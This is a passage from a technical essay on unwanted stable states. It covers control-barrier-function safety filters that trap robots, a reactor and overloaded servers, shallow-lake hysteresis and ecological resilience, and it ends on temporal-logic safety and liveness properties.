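A robot at (0, 5) is on the far side of the pillar from the goal, and its nominal action is (0, −5). There h = 3 and ∇h = (0, 4). With α(h) = h, η = −20 + 3 = −17, so the filter reduces the action to (0, −0.75). At (0, 4), where the robot touches the pillar, the nominal action is (0, −4), h = 0, ∇h = (0, 2) and η = −8. The filter reduces this action to (0, 0), so the robot stops there. The filter has therefore added a second rest state to the one the nominal controller already had.

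### Where the added rest states lie

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, study such filters for general systems dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u whose nominal controller converges to the goal from everywhere. They prove that every rest state the filter adds lies on the boundary of the safe set. Where the filter leaves the action unchanged, the system follows the nominal controller and can rest only at the goal. Where the filter intervenes, it allows exactly the fastest permitted approach to the boundary, so dh/dt = −α(h). At a rest state dh/dt is zero, so α(h) = 0 and therefore h = 0.

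For the robot, an added rest state is a point on the edge where

k(x) = δ∇h(x) for some δ < 0,

which means that the nominal action points straight into the pillar. Under the nominal controller above, this happens only at (0, 4). At (0, 2), on the near side, the nominal action points away from the pillar and the filter does nothing.

Mestres and colleagues also show that these rest states don't depend on which barrier function the engineer picks for a given safe set. On the boundary, α(h) is zero for any α, and the gradients of two suitable barrier functions for the same set differ only in length, so rescaling δ compensates for the difference. Changing α alters how quickly the system approaches the boundary, but it doesn't remove a rest state or change whether it is stable. To do either, the engineer has to change something else, such as the nominal controller, the shape of the safe set or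 the weights the program gives to changes in different parts of the action.

### When the robot parks behind the pillar for good

Whether the stop at (0, 4) matters depends on what happens after a small push. Let the nominal action be (−s x₁, −x₂), where s is the sideways gain, and describe a robot on the pillar's edge by its angle φ from the far point, so that its position is (sin φ, 3 + cos φ). The filter cancels the motion into the pillar and leaves the motion along the edge, which is

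dφ/dt = sin φ · (3 − (s − 1) cos φ).

With s = 1, this equals 3 sin φ, so the angle grows and the robot slides round the pillar. An initial angle of 0.001 radians reaches 1 radian in about 2.3 units of time. The point (0, 4) is a saddle, and only a robot that starts exactly on the line behind the pillar gets stuck there.

With s = 5 the equation becomes dφ/dt = sin φ · (3 − 4 cos φ), which is close to −φ for small angles. A robot pushed sideways now slides back, so (0, 4) is asymptotically stable. The right-hand side is also zero where cos φ = 3/4, about 41 degrees to either side, which adds two rest states at (±0.66, 3.75), both saddles. A robot on the edge between them returns to (0, 4), and a robot beyond them slides towards the goal.

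Near φ = 0, the same equation becomes dφ/dt ≈ (4 − s)φ, so the far point is stable when s > 4, meaning the sideways gain is more than four times the other. The two extra rest states also exist only when s > 4, because otherwise cos φ = 3/(s − 1) has no solutions away from φ = 0. For a pillar of radius r whose centre is a distance D from the goal, the threshold for s is 1 + D/r, so a wide pillar close to the goal is more likely to trap a robot than a thin, distant one. Mestres and colleagues find the same threshold in their classification of circular obstacles.

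A high sideways gain is harmful because it lines the robot up with the goal too early. Without the filter, a robot starting at (4, 8) with s = 5 would reach a height of 4 with a sideways offset of only 0.125, directly behind the pillar. With s = 1, it would follow a straight line that misses the pillar by 0.34.

At the trap, the robot meets every safety condition but stays behind the pillar permanently. It touches the pillar without entering it, and dh/dt = 0, as the barrier condition allows. All trajectories are bounded, and the goal is still asymptotically stable, since a robot that starts close to it reaches it. The Lyapunov function V = (5x₁² + x₂²)/2 never increases along any trajectory. Along the pillar's edge, V is 8 at the trap and 8.125 at the two saddles, so the trap is a shallow local minimum along that edge, and a controller that only decreases V can't move the robot out.

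Mestres and colleagues prove a rule for counting the added rest states. In the plane, with one bounded unsafe region and every added rest state either stable or a saddle, there are 2l − 1 added rest states, of which l are saddles and l − 1 are stable. The robot with s = 1 has one saddle (l = 1), and with s = 5 it has two saddles and one stable point (l = 2). In outline, the paths leading into the l saddles cut the safe region into l pieces, each containing exactly one stable rest state. One of these is the goal, which leaves l − 1 unwanted ones. Engineers can use the rule to check hand calculations, since someone who finds two added rest states around a single pillar has probably missed one.

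Since l is at least 1, one saddle always remains. Mestres and colleagues trace this limit to a 1987 result of Daniel Koditschek, which implies that when the unsafe region is bounded, no safe controller can bring the robot to the goal from every starting point. A robot that starts far to one side passes the pillar on the left, and one that starts far to the other side passes it on the right. Under a continuous controller, a robot that starts at some point in between does neither. At best, an engineer can leave a single saddle, and almost no starting points lead the robot to it.

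### Asking the program for progress as well

Some designs have no separate nominal controller and ask the quadratic program for progress directly. They minimise ‖u‖² + pw² subject to

dV/dt ≤ −γ(V) + w and dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The function γ sets how fast V should fall. The slack variable w lets the system fall short of that rate, with a penalty set by p. The safety constraint must always hold, but the required decrease in V can be relaxed, which guarantees that the program has a solution even where the two conflict.

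Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada proved in 2020 that this design can create stable unwanted rest states. In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* they simulate a pillar of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3), with weights of 6 and 1 in V. The threshold 1 + D/r is 3 here, so a ratio of 6 should produce a trap. In the simulation, a robot that starts as far away as (4, 4) still ends up against the pillar. They explain that the rest state is stable where the contour of V bends more sharply than the obstacle's edge. In the earlier example, the contour through (0, 4) has curvature s/4 and the pillar has curvature 1, so the condition is again s > 4.

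This kind of program can also create rest states inside the safe set, far from any boundary. Suppose the owner of the algae pond, dx/dt = x + u, wants the algae gone and uses V = x²/2, γ(V) = V and p = 2. Solving the program gives the closed loop

dx/dt = x(1 − x²)/(1 + 2x²).

If a little algae remains, it grows to one tonne and stays there, because for small x the controller is penalized less for using the slack than for harvesting. The intended rest state at 0 is therefore unstable. Raising p to 200 moves the unwanted rest state to 0.1 tonnes, but no finite value of p removes it. This happens even without a barrier, so the slack alone causes it.

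### Rooms, corners and walls

A safety filter can add a stable rest state even when the safe region is convex and has no obstacle in it. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a round room, h = 10 − x₁² − (x₂ − 2)², and the nominal action (−5x₁ + 8x₂, −2x₁ + 3x₂). Without walls, the robot reaches the origin from every starting point under this controller, but it often moves outwards first. At (3, 3), on the wall, the nominal action is (9, 3), which points straight out of the room. The filter cancels the whole action and the robot stays where it is. That rest state is stable, and a saddle lies near it at (3.16, 2.12). Under the same conditions as before, the number of added rest states is even for a bounded, connected safe region in the plane, and half of them are saddles.

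The same controller fails in another way when the safe set, x₁ ≤ 3, has a straight wall as its boundary. When the robot is at the wall and the nominal action points into it, the filter leaves only the motion along the wall, dx₂/dt = 3x₂ − 6. This velocity is zero at (3, 2), but a robot at (3, 2.1) accelerates along the wall and never comes back, though it stays in the safe set. A search for rest points would find (3, 2) and classify it as unstable, but could easily miss the runaway motion next to it.

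Corners can trap a robot even under the simple controller (−x₁, −x₂). For example, two overlapping pillars of radius 1, centred at (−0.8, 3) and (0.8, 3), form a notch at (0, 3.6), where the robot can't move towards the goal without entering a pillar. If pushed a little to either side, it slides back into the notch. It slides in from anywhere on the edge between two saddles, at about (±1.06, 3.97). An engineer who checks each pillar separately will find one harmless saddle per pillar and miss the notch. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) derives the general conditions for rest states at such intersections.

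In the plane, a steep enough linear α rules out endless loops, so every bounded path ends at a rest state and the list of rest states covers every outcome. This is not true in three dimensions, where Mestres and colleagues construct a case in which the system circles behind a ball forever, always touching it. The check must then also cover repeating paths.

Engineers usually can't write down and solve the closed loop for a neural network or a filter on generated text. Instead, they can run many simulations from different starting states and record where the system stops. This finds large basins of attraction but can miss small ones. If a basin contains 1% of starting states, 100 random runs will miss it about 37% of the time, and 300 runs about 5% of the time.

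### What the remedies can do

The simplest remedy is to retune the nominal controller. In the pillar example, swapping the gains to get (−x₁, −5x₂) gives dφ/dt = sin φ · (15 + 4 cos φ), so the robot slides away from the far point instead of getting trapped there. Both controllers have eigenvalues −1 and −5, so without a filter they bring the robot home at the same two rates. Mestres and colleagues prove a general result for a circular obstacle when the controller can push in every direction of the plane: for any pair of negative eigenvalues, one choice of gains leaves a stable trap and another leaves a single saddle. Specifying only how fast the system must converge therefore doesn't determine whether it gets stuck.

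Retuning the gains for one obstacle can create a trap at another. With a second pillar at (3, 0), the swapped gains create a stable trap behind it, at (4, 0). Equal gains work for both pillars but fail in the notch. Mestres and colleagues also describe a system with a single control input and a U-shaped obstacle that is open on the side away from the goal. No linear nominal controller that stabilises the system at the goal removes the stable rest state inside the U. They leave open whether a nonlinear controller could, and one that plans a route round the obstacle seems the natural candidate.

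Other remedies change the program. In 2020 Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada proposed rotating the Lyapunov function as the robot nears an obstacle, with an extra constraint to keep the gradients of V and h from lining up there. In their simulations of one simple and two nonlinear systems, robots that had previously got stuck reached the goal. Their theorem assumes a convex barrier function and a controller that can push in every direction. It rules out rest states on the boundary but does not prove that the robot reaches the goal from every starting point. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, object that the theorem also assumes the enlarged program always has a solution.

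Their modified program needs no such assumption. It eliminates all unwanted rest states in the interior of the safe set, like the one-tonne state of the pond, and makes the goal locally asymptotically stable, which the original program did not guarantee. It also removes one type of boundary rest state, but others can remain, so a robot that starts far from the goal may still get stuck.

Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, look for a Lyapunov function V that is compatible with the obstacles' barriers, meaning that the program creates no stable rest state except the minimum of V. For the single pillar, any V with s below 4 is compatible. Their controller starts from an incompatible V, computes a compatible one and smoothly reshapes V where necessary. They derive the method for quadratic functions, and for linear systems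 and systems that stay still without input and can be pushed in every direction. The framework covers elliptical obstacles but not the U-shaped one.

Two other remedies call for caution. One is to perturb the constraints to free a stuck system. Reis and Aguiar warn that this can push the system out of the safe set if it is stuck on the boundary, which is the only place it can get stuck in a filter with a single barrier. The other, described by Reis and colleagues in their review of remedies, is to train neural networks to predict how long a system will stay stuck and adjust α accordingly. With a single barrier, adjusting α may change which starting points lead to the trap, but it affects neither the trap's existence nor its stability.

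The prospects are better for a straight boundary, because a half-plane has no hole for the robot to go round. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives conditions under which a linear system with one such boundary converges to its goal from everywhere, has an unwanted rest state, or runs away as the robot did along the wall. The paper also turns the search for a good nominal controller into a linear matrix inequality, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. For the wall at x₁ = 3, the plain controller (−x₁, −x₂) is enough. With h = 3 − x₁ and α(h) = h, the barrier condition becomes x₁ ≥ x₁ − 3, which holds everywhere, so the filter never has to act.

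These results concern small, known equations, and nothing comparable exists for a learned agent in an open environment. The practical lesson for someone judging a specification is to ask for the list of rest states with the filter in place, and for an updated list after any remedy.

### A reactor that settles cold

Unwanted rest states don't need a filter. A stirred tank reactor is a vessel into which cold feed flows continuously while product flows out. The reaction gives off heat and runs faster when the contents are warm. A simplified model, in which the composition adjusts at once to the temperature T, is

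dT/dt = −(T − 300) + 200X(T) + u.

Here X is the fraction of the feed that reacts, u is heating or cooling, and time is measured in units of the average stay in the tank. The feed arrives at 300 kelvin, and complete conversion would warm the contents by 200 kelvin. Suppose X/(1 − X) = exp(10,000/400 − 10,000/T), a typical form for a reaction that speeds up sharply with temperature.

With u = 0, the system has three rest states: one at about 300 kelvin, where almost nothing reacts (X = 0.0002), one at 400 kelvin, where half the feed reacts, and one at about 499 kelvin, where nearly all of it does. A small rise above 400 kelvin produces 3.1 times as much extra heat as the outflow carries away, so deviations from the 400 kelvin state grow. The other two states are stable.

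If the vessel can't withstand more than 450 kelvin, the plant can't use the hot state and has to run at 400. It then needs a controller to make 400 kelvin asymptotically stable, such as u = −5(T − 400), which cools the reactor when it is too warm and heats it when it is too cold. The cold state is stable without a controller and is 150 kelvin below the limit. An engineer who required only stability and a safe temperature would have to accept the cold state, even though the reactor makes no product there.

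Equipment limits also change which rest states exist. With unlimited heating and cooling, this controller has only one, at 400 kelvin. If u is limited to between −40 and 40, the behaviour near 400 kelvin is unchanged and the local stability proof still holds, but a second stable state appears at about 343 kelvin, where the heater runs at full power and 1.6% of the feed reacts. The basin of attraction of the productive state extends only from about 378 to 430 kelvin. If a batch of cold feed takes the reactor below 378, it cools to the cold state and stays there. Above 430, it runs away towards a hot state. The heater is also too weak to start the plant from cold, which takes a u of about 49. A check that left the heater's limit out of the closed loop would miss the cold state, the limits of the basin and the startup problem.

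### Servers that stay overloaded

Computer services can get stuck in a similar way. In 2021, Bronson and colleagues introduced the term "metastable failure" for cases where a trigger overloads a system and the overload continues after the trigger has gone. Huang and colleagues studied such failures in companies' incident reports in 2022. Retries often sustain the overload.

Suppose a group of servers can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A caller who gets no answer within a second gives up and tries once more, but the servers still process the abandoned request when its turn comes. The state is the backlog q, the number of requests waiting. While q is below 1,000, answers arrive in time and demand is 700, so the backlog shrinks by 300 a second. Above 1,000, every request times out and the caller sends it again, so demand is 1,400 and the backlog grows by 400 a second until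 the queue is full, say at 9,000.

This system has two stable rest states, an empty queue and a full one, separated by a backlog of 1,000 requests. If the servers freeze for five seconds while requests keep arriving, the backlog reaches 1,000 after 1.4 seconds and 6,000 by the end of the freeze. The servers then return at full capacity, but demand stays at 1,400 requests per second, and the queue is full 7.5 seconds later. From then on, the servers spend all their capacity on requests that nobody is waiting for any more. A dashboard of requests handled per second shows 1,000, compared with 700 on a normal day, so the service looks busier than usual.

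At a load of 400 requests a second, the same freeze produces a backlog of 3,000. Demand with retries is 800, below the capacity of 1,000, so the backlog falls by 200 a second. After ten seconds answers arrive in time again, and less than two seconds later the queue is empty. The full queue is a rest state only at loads above 500, where the doubled demand exceeds capacity. With three retries per request instead of one, that threshold would be 250. A load test at 700 requests a second that starts with an empty queue would pass every time, because the system never enters the full queue's basin of attraction.

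Operators can restore the stuck service by turning retries off, which brings demand back to 700 and empties the full queue in 30 seconds. Removing the bad rest state beforehand is better. If the callers' software limits retries to 10% of normal traffic, demand at a load of 700 never exceeds 770, and the service recovers from any backlog without help. However, some callers will not get a retry that would have succeeded.

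## Judging whether a stable state is a good one: examples from ecology

A shallow lake can settle into either of two stable states, one with clear water and plants growing on the bottom, the other with water turned green by algae. Proving that both states are stable doesn't establish which one to aim for. Managers of fisheries, forests and pastures long treated stability as a goal in itself. Ecologists had to learn to ask whether a state is desirable separately from whether it lasts.

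### A lake with two stable states

Phosphorus from fertiliser, manure and sewage feeds microscopic algae. The algae cloud the water, the plants on the bottom lose their light, and the water fleas that eat algae disappear along with the plants (Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2000, *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*). In a clean lake, iron compounds hold phosphorus in the mud, but when large amounts of algae sink and rot, they use up the oxygen near the bottom, and the iron compounds release their phosphorus, which feeds more algae (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001, *From Metaphor to Measurement*).

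Mäler and colleagues use a standard model of this process,

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²).

Here x is the phosphorus in the water and its algae, and a is the inflow from the surrounding land. The term bx is the loss to the sediment, the outflow and other organisms. The last term is the release from the sediment, which is close to zero in clean water and levels off at 1 in very dirty water.

With b = 0.52 and a = 0.05, dx/dt is zero at x = 0.126, 0.579 and 1.314. The slope of the right-hand side, −b + 2x/(1 + x²)², is −0.28 at the first point, +0.13 at the second and −0.17 at the third. A negative slope means the lake returns to that point after a small push, so the clear state at 0.126 and the turbid state at 1.314 are both asymptotically stable. The unstable point at 0.579 divides their basins of attraction, so a lake that starts at 0.57 becomes clear and one that starts at 0.59 becomes turbid.

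In the clear state, the sediment supplies 24% of the phosphorus entering the water and the land supplies the rest. In the turbid state, the sediment supplies 93%, so cutting the inflow from the land does little to clear a lake that is already turbid.

### Why the lake doesn't return the way it came

If farming intensifies and the inflow slowly rises from 0.05, the clear state moves up and the dividing point moves down until they meet at x = 0.31, when the inflow reaches about 0.073. Above that inflow, neither exists, and the lake moves to its only remaining state, the turbid one, at about x = 1.44.

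The farmers now cut the inflow back to 0.07. The clear state exists again, but the lake is in the other basin and stays green, even when the inflow is cut to 0.05 and then 0.03. The turbid state disappears only when the inflow falls below about 0.020, where it meets the dividing point at x = 0.96. The lake then clears, and x falls to about 0.04. To restore the clear water, the farmers have to cut the inflow to 73% below the level at which the lake turned green.

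This dependence on history is called hysteresis. At any inflow between 0.020 and 0.073 the lake may be clear or turbid, and measuring the inflow alone won't show which.

The strength of the effect depends on the loss rate b. Mäler and colleagues use b = 0.6, for which the lake turns turbid at an inflow of 0.1021 and clears again at 0.0898, so cutting the inflow by 12% is enough to reverse the change. When b is above about 0.65, each inflow has only one stable state and there is no hysteresis. When b is 0.5 or below, the change is irreversible. With b = 0.48, for example, the turbid state persists at x = 1.33 even if the inflow stops. The lake can then be cleared only by changing b itself, which Mäler and colleagues suggest doing by releasing certain fish.

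They also report that estimates of these parameters vary considerably from lake to lake. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* reaches a similar conclusion with PCLake, a much more detailed model that includes plants and a simple food web. In that model, the critical inflow is lower for lakes that are larger, deeper or slower to exchange their water, so a manager can't apply one lake's threshold to another.

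### Fast return or a wide basin

At an inflow of 0.05, which state is more stable depends on the measure. The clear state is more stable by speed of return, because a small deviation from it halves in about 2.5 units of time, compared with about 4.2 for the turbid state.

The turbid state is more stable than the clear one when stability is measured by distance to the dividing point. The clear lake is 0.45 away from that point and the turbid lake is 0.73 away. If a storm washes 0.5 units of phosphorus into the clear lake, its phosphorus level rises to 0.626, which is past the dividing point, and the lake turns green. If a treatment removes 0.5 units from the turbid lake, its level drops to 0.814 and then returns to 1.314.

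| Inflow a | Clear state: return rate | Clear state: distance to dividing point | Turbid state: return rate | Turbid state: distance to dividing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1.02 |

The clear state is more stable on both measures at an inflow of 0.03, and the turbid state is more stable on both at 0.07. Within the clear state, both measures fall as the inflow rises, so a manager could use either as a warning that the lake is approaching its threshold.

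The ecologist C. S. Holling made this distinction central to his field. His *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) defined stability as the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, so a system that returns faster is more stable. It defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and keep the same relationships between populations. His *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996) changed the labels, using "engineering resilience" for speed of return and resistance to disturbance, and "ecological resilience" for the size of disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to another regime. "Resilience" can now refer to either a return rate of 0.28 or a distance of 0.45, so readers have to check which meaning an author intends.

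One of Holling's main examples was the spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canadian forests. It is very rare between outbreaks, which occur only in mature forest after a run of dry years. During an outbreak, it kills large numbers of balsam fir. Spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out, then have room to grow, and young fir grows back. Holling counted six outbreaks since the early 1700s. The budworm population is highly unstable in his 1973 sense, yet the forest has kept the same species throughout.

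Holling's 1996 essay argues that managers who suppress such swings can make things worse. Insecticide spraying in the 1950s and 1960s protected the foliage and the paper industry, but it left moderate infestations over large, uniform areas of forest, which he considered vulnerable to a bigger outbreak than any before. He gives a similar account of African grasslands, where wild herds grazed heavily and then moved on, which favoured deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses for a time. Ranchers replaced this with steady, moderate grazing, and more productive but drought-sensitive grasses took over. The next drought could then turn the land into shrub.

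These are plausible mechanisms, but Holling goes further and concludes that reducing variability inevitably reduces resilience. His evidence includes the range of internal body temperatures that animals can survive. This range is about 40 degrees Celsius wide for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded water animals and 20 for birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature tightly. But these groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that regulation caused the narrower range. Holling also points out that birds and mammals have done very well despite the narrower range.

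Distance to the dividing point is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out how hard the lake is to move. Carpenter and colleagues call this property resistance. A system with a narrow basin can outlast one with a wide basin if the same force moves it less. The risk also depends on how large disturbances are likely to be. Phosphorus in farm soil raises the risk both by shrinking the clear state's basin and by making the pulses after heavy rain larger. Carpenter and colleagues recommend tracking soil phosphorus because it is easy to measure, unlike the basin.

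### How often nature has two stable states

The most direct test is to push an ecosystem out of one state, stop pushing and see where it settles. Managers of shallow lakes do this when they remove fish that eat water fleas or stir up the mud. In 2007 Søndergaard and colleagues reviewed more than 70 restoration projects, mainly in shallow Danish and Dutch lakes. In over half of the fish-removal projects, algae fell to less than half their earlier level within a few years. But in most of the lakes with longer records, the water was turbid again within ten years. The early improvement shows that a temporary push can clear a lake for years, but the relapse suggests that at those nutrient levels the clear state either was unstable or had a very small basin.

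At Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, too many things changed at once for a clean test. Carpenter and colleagues recount that diverting sewage from the lake, a project complete by 1971, improved the water only slightly. Fertiliser, larger dairy herds and spreading suburbs had replaced the phosphorus from the sewage, so the inflow may hardly have fallen, and the weak recovery is not clear evidence of hysteresis. In the 1980s managers stocked the lake with walleye and pike, which eat the small fish that eat water fleas. The water improved for a few years, but then anglers caught many of the stocked fish, and the rains of 1993 washed in more phosphorus than anyone had measured there before. A project begun in 1998 aimed to halve the pollution from fields and building sites. In the model, halving the inflow from the level at which the lake flipped would restore it if b were 0.6 but not if b were 0.52.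 Carpenter and colleagues note that the data needed to fit such a model to a real lake are rarely available.

Holling's 1973 review contains two cases with a clearer design. In 1939 an experimental fishery on Windermere, in England, began trapping perch, and their numbers fell drastically within three years. Trapping in the north basin ended in 1947, but by the time of the review the perch had shown no sign of recovering. In the western United States, a 17-year experiment varied the number of cattle on dry grassland that trees and shrubs were invading. Once the trees were big and dense enough to take most of the soil moisture, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back.

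Holling admits that his sample is biased, since few cases have long records. Some badly disturbed systems recovered completely, mostly where species could move back in from elsewhere. Several lakes improved gradually after towns diverted their sewage, at a pace that depended on how much phosphorus had built up in the mud. If observations end too early, such a slow recovery can be mistaken for a second stable state.

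On temperate rocky coasts, sea urchins can graze a kelp forest down to bare rock, which ecologists call an urchin barren. In 2015, Ling and colleagues combined surveys of 13 reef systems with 57 field manipulations. They found that kelp recovers only once urchin biomass falls to about a tenth of the level at which overgrazing begins. This hysteresis is comparable to that in the lake model or larger, and the evidence for it is partly experimental.

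Ecologists still disagree about how common such cases are. In 2005 Schröder and colleagues found 35 direct experiments in the literature and judged 21 to be valid tests. Thirteen of these showed alternative stable states and eight did not. Some ecologists consider their standard too strict because it required hysteresis, and a system can have two stable states and still switch back along the same path.

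The most serious challenge to the best-known example, shallow lakes, came in 2023, when Davidson and colleagues analysed records from 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. If many lakes had two stable states, the records should fall into two groups, with very different amounts of algae at the same nutrient level. Instead, when they averaged the data over more than three years, algae simply rose with nutrients. Some lakes may still have two stable states, but this is probably a poor default assumption for an untested lake.

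### Extinction as a stable state

A population can also have two stable states, and one of them can be zero. Holling's 1973 review explains how this happens. When animals are scarce, they have trouble finding mates, so below some threshold density there are fewer births than deaths. A simple equation with this property is

dN/dt = rN(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K),

where N is the number of animals, A is the threshold and K is the number that the habitat can support. Let A = 20, K = 100 and r = 0.1 per year. A population of 30 grows by about one animal a year at first and eventually approaches 100. A population of 15 shrinks by about one animal every three years, and the decline continues to zero. Near zero the equation is approximately dN/dt = −0.1N, so extinction is asymptotically stable, and its basin of attraction runs from 0 to 20. Releasing 15 animals into the empty habitat would fail, because they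 would start inside that basin.

In the predator–prey model that Holling describes, a very large prey population also dies out, because it sets off swings so wide that prey numbers later fall below the survival threshold.

A population may collapse without any warning in the earlier numbers. The lake trout catch in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, then rose noticeably for four years. By the 1950s the trout had almost disappeared because they had stopped reproducing. Holling cites the explanation that fishing was already at the limit of what the population could bear when an invading parasite, the sea lamprey, added a few more deaths. The catch had looked stable while the population was losing its ability to withstand even a small additional loss.

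An ecologist who wants a formal condition that rules out extinction can require permanence, which the mathematicians Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund studied in detail. A community of species is permanent if its populations stay bounded and there is a number δ > 0 such that

lim inf N_i(t) ≥ δ as t → ∞, for every species i,

from every starting state in which all the species are present. The lim inf is the lowest level that a population keeps coming back to, or close to, in the long run. The starting numbers may be below δ, but every species must eventually rise to about that level and stay there.

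The population with a threshold of 20 is not permanent, because it goes extinct if it starts between 0 and 20. Without the threshold, the equation becomes dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) and every positive population approaches 100, so the population is permanent.

It matters that the same δ has to work for every starting state. The classic predator–prey equations of Lotka and Volterra show why. In their simplest form,

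dx/dt = x(1 − y) and dy/dt = y(x − 1),

where x is the prey and y the predator, each measured relative to its equilibrium. The equilibrium at (1, 1) is Lyapunov stable, and the populations around it cycle forever without reaching zero. If the prey peaks at twice its equilibrium level, it later falls to 0.41 of that level. If it peaks at ten times the equilibrium level, it falls to 0.00045. Larger cycles go lower still, so no single δ works and the system is not permanent. In a real population, a few deaths at the bottom of such a cycle would finish it off.

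For two competing species, checking permanence is straightforward. Suppose

dN₁/dt = N₁(1 − N₁ − cN₂) and dN₂/dt = N₂(1 − N₂ − cN₁).

If the second species has the habitat to itself, it settles at 1. A few individuals of the first species then grow at the rate 1 − c. With c = 0.5 the rate is positive, so each species can recover from rarity while the other is abundant. Both then approach 2/3 from any starting point where both are present, and the community is permanent. With c = 1.5 the rate is negative. The equilibrium with both species at 0.4 is unstable, and from almost every starting point one species goes extinct. A larger community needs a stricter check, because its species may recover from rarity in some combinations but not in others.

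Permanence doesn't require an equilibrium, so a forest whose insect and tree populations swing widely forever can be permanent, provided they stay above some minimum δ. This makes permanence closer to Holling's idea of persistence than to fast return to equilibrium. But it falls short as a standard for a good state. δ can be any positive number, so a minimum of 0.001 fish is enough. Permanence also requires every species in the equations to survive, including pests, so a permanent forest model keeps the budworm as well as the fir.

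### Resilience of what, to what?

If resilience only means that a state can absorb disturbance, bad states can have it too. Carpenter and colleagues give polluted water supplies and dictatorships as examples. They contrast resilience with sustainability, which includes a preference about which states are worth keeping. According to *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, a descriptive concept of resilience leaves such preferences out, so a polluted lake can be highly resilient and still undesirable to people. A lake manager tries to preserve the resilience of a clear state and break down the resilience of a turbid one.

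Carpenter and colleagues therefore ask anyone who claims that a system is resilient, "resilience of what to what?" For the lake, they mean the resilience of the clear-water state to a short-term increase in phosphorus from weather or human activity. For the dry pastures of western New South Wales in Australia, they mean the resilience of a mixture of grass and shrubs to short-term changes in climate, grazing and fire. Both can be measured, at least in a model. The measure for the lake is the distance of 0.45, in units of phosphorus, and for the pasture it is the amount of grass root that the land can lose before shrubs take over.

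The answer should also specify a time period and an area. Iron axes helped early farming societies survive by letting them clear more forest, until so little forest was left that the soil could no longer recover between crops. A region that gets through a drought on imported supplies is resilient only as long as someone elsewhere can pay for them. If the state supports many such regions at once, its own resilience may be in doubt.

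Naming the state does not settle whether it is good, and people who depend on it may disagree. Shrubs in New South Wales reduce the grass that sheep need, so wool producers have reason to call the shrubby state degraded. But goats eat shrubs as well as grass, and as the price of wool fell and demand for goat meat grew, some landholders switched to goats. For them, palatable shrubs became fodder. Even wool producers don't always want the grass back. Carpenter and colleagues report that where shrubs compete only weakly with grass, restoring the grass costs more than it earns, because the land must go without sheep long enough for grass to build up and carry a fire.

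The same conflict exists at the lake, where farmers benefit from a high inflow of phosphorus, and fishermen, water companies and swimmers from clear water. Mäler and colleagues combine these interests in one formula for welfare,

ln a − cx²,

where c is the weight that a community gives to clean water. For b = 0.6, compare a clear lake (a = 0.1, x = 0.33) with a turbid one (a = 0.2108, x = 1.51). If c = 1, the clear lake scores −2.41 and the turbid lake −3.84, so the clear lake is better. If c = 0.3, the scores are −2.34 and −2.24, and the turbid lake is slightly better. Mäler and colleagues find that the best choice switches to a turbid state once c falls to about 0.36. The equation for the lake is the same in both cases, so no further study of its stability could settle the disagreement.

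The objection that "undesirable" depends on whose interests count is therefore correct, and it is a good reason to state the weights openly. But a stable state can still suit nobody. Suppose two communities share the lake, both with c = 1, and each chooses its own inflow without an agreement. Mäler and colleagues show that they can end up in the turbid state, each adding 0.1054 and having a welfare of about −4.5, compared with −3.1 if they shared an inflow of 0.1 in a clear lake. Neither can restore the lake alone, because even if one stopped polluting entirely, the other's 0.1054 would still be above the 0.1021 at which a clear lake turns turbid. They would have to agree to cut the total from 0.2108 to below 0.0898, wait for the water to clear, and only then let the total rise to 0.1.

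## Writing down what the system must get done

If the two communities at the lake agreed only on a limit of 0.1 units of phosphorus, a green lake could stay green forever. They also have to require that the water clears. Temporal logic, which computer scientists use to specify programs, can express both requirements.

### Traces and temporal logic

Suppose two delivery robots share a lift, and a controller decides which of them may use it. Let r₁ mean that robot 1 asks for the lift and g₁ mean that the controller grants it to robot 1; r₂ and g₂ mean the same for robot 2. A trace records the system's state at each step of a run. In one trace, robot 1 asks at step 0 and robot 2 at step 1, and the controller grants the lift to robot 1 at step 2 and to robot 2 at step 4. Traces are infinite, so if a run ends, the trace repeats its last state forever.

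Temporal logic adds three signs to the usual ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then):

- G p (always): p is true now and at every later step.
- F p (eventually): p is true now or at some later step.
- X p (next): p is true at the next step.

In the example, X r₂ and F g₁ are true at step 0. The signs can be combined, and their order matters. G F g₁ means that robot 1 gets the lift again and again without end, while F G g₁ means that from some step on it has the lift permanently. Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, writes □ for G and ◇ for F.

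An engineer might want the controller never to grant two requests at once, and to grant every request from robot 1 eventually:

G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂)

G(r₁ → F g₁)

An inert controller grants nothing, so it never grants two requests at once. But it violates G(r₁ → F g₁) on every trace in which robot 1 requests the lift.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport described safety and liveness in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985) gave liveness an exact definition. The paper treats a property as a set of traces. A system has the property if all its traces belong to the set.

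P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every continuation β. In other words, any violation happens at a definite step, and nothing later can repair it. For example, if the controller grants the lift to both robots at step 7, the trace has broken the ban on double grants, whatever happens afterwards.

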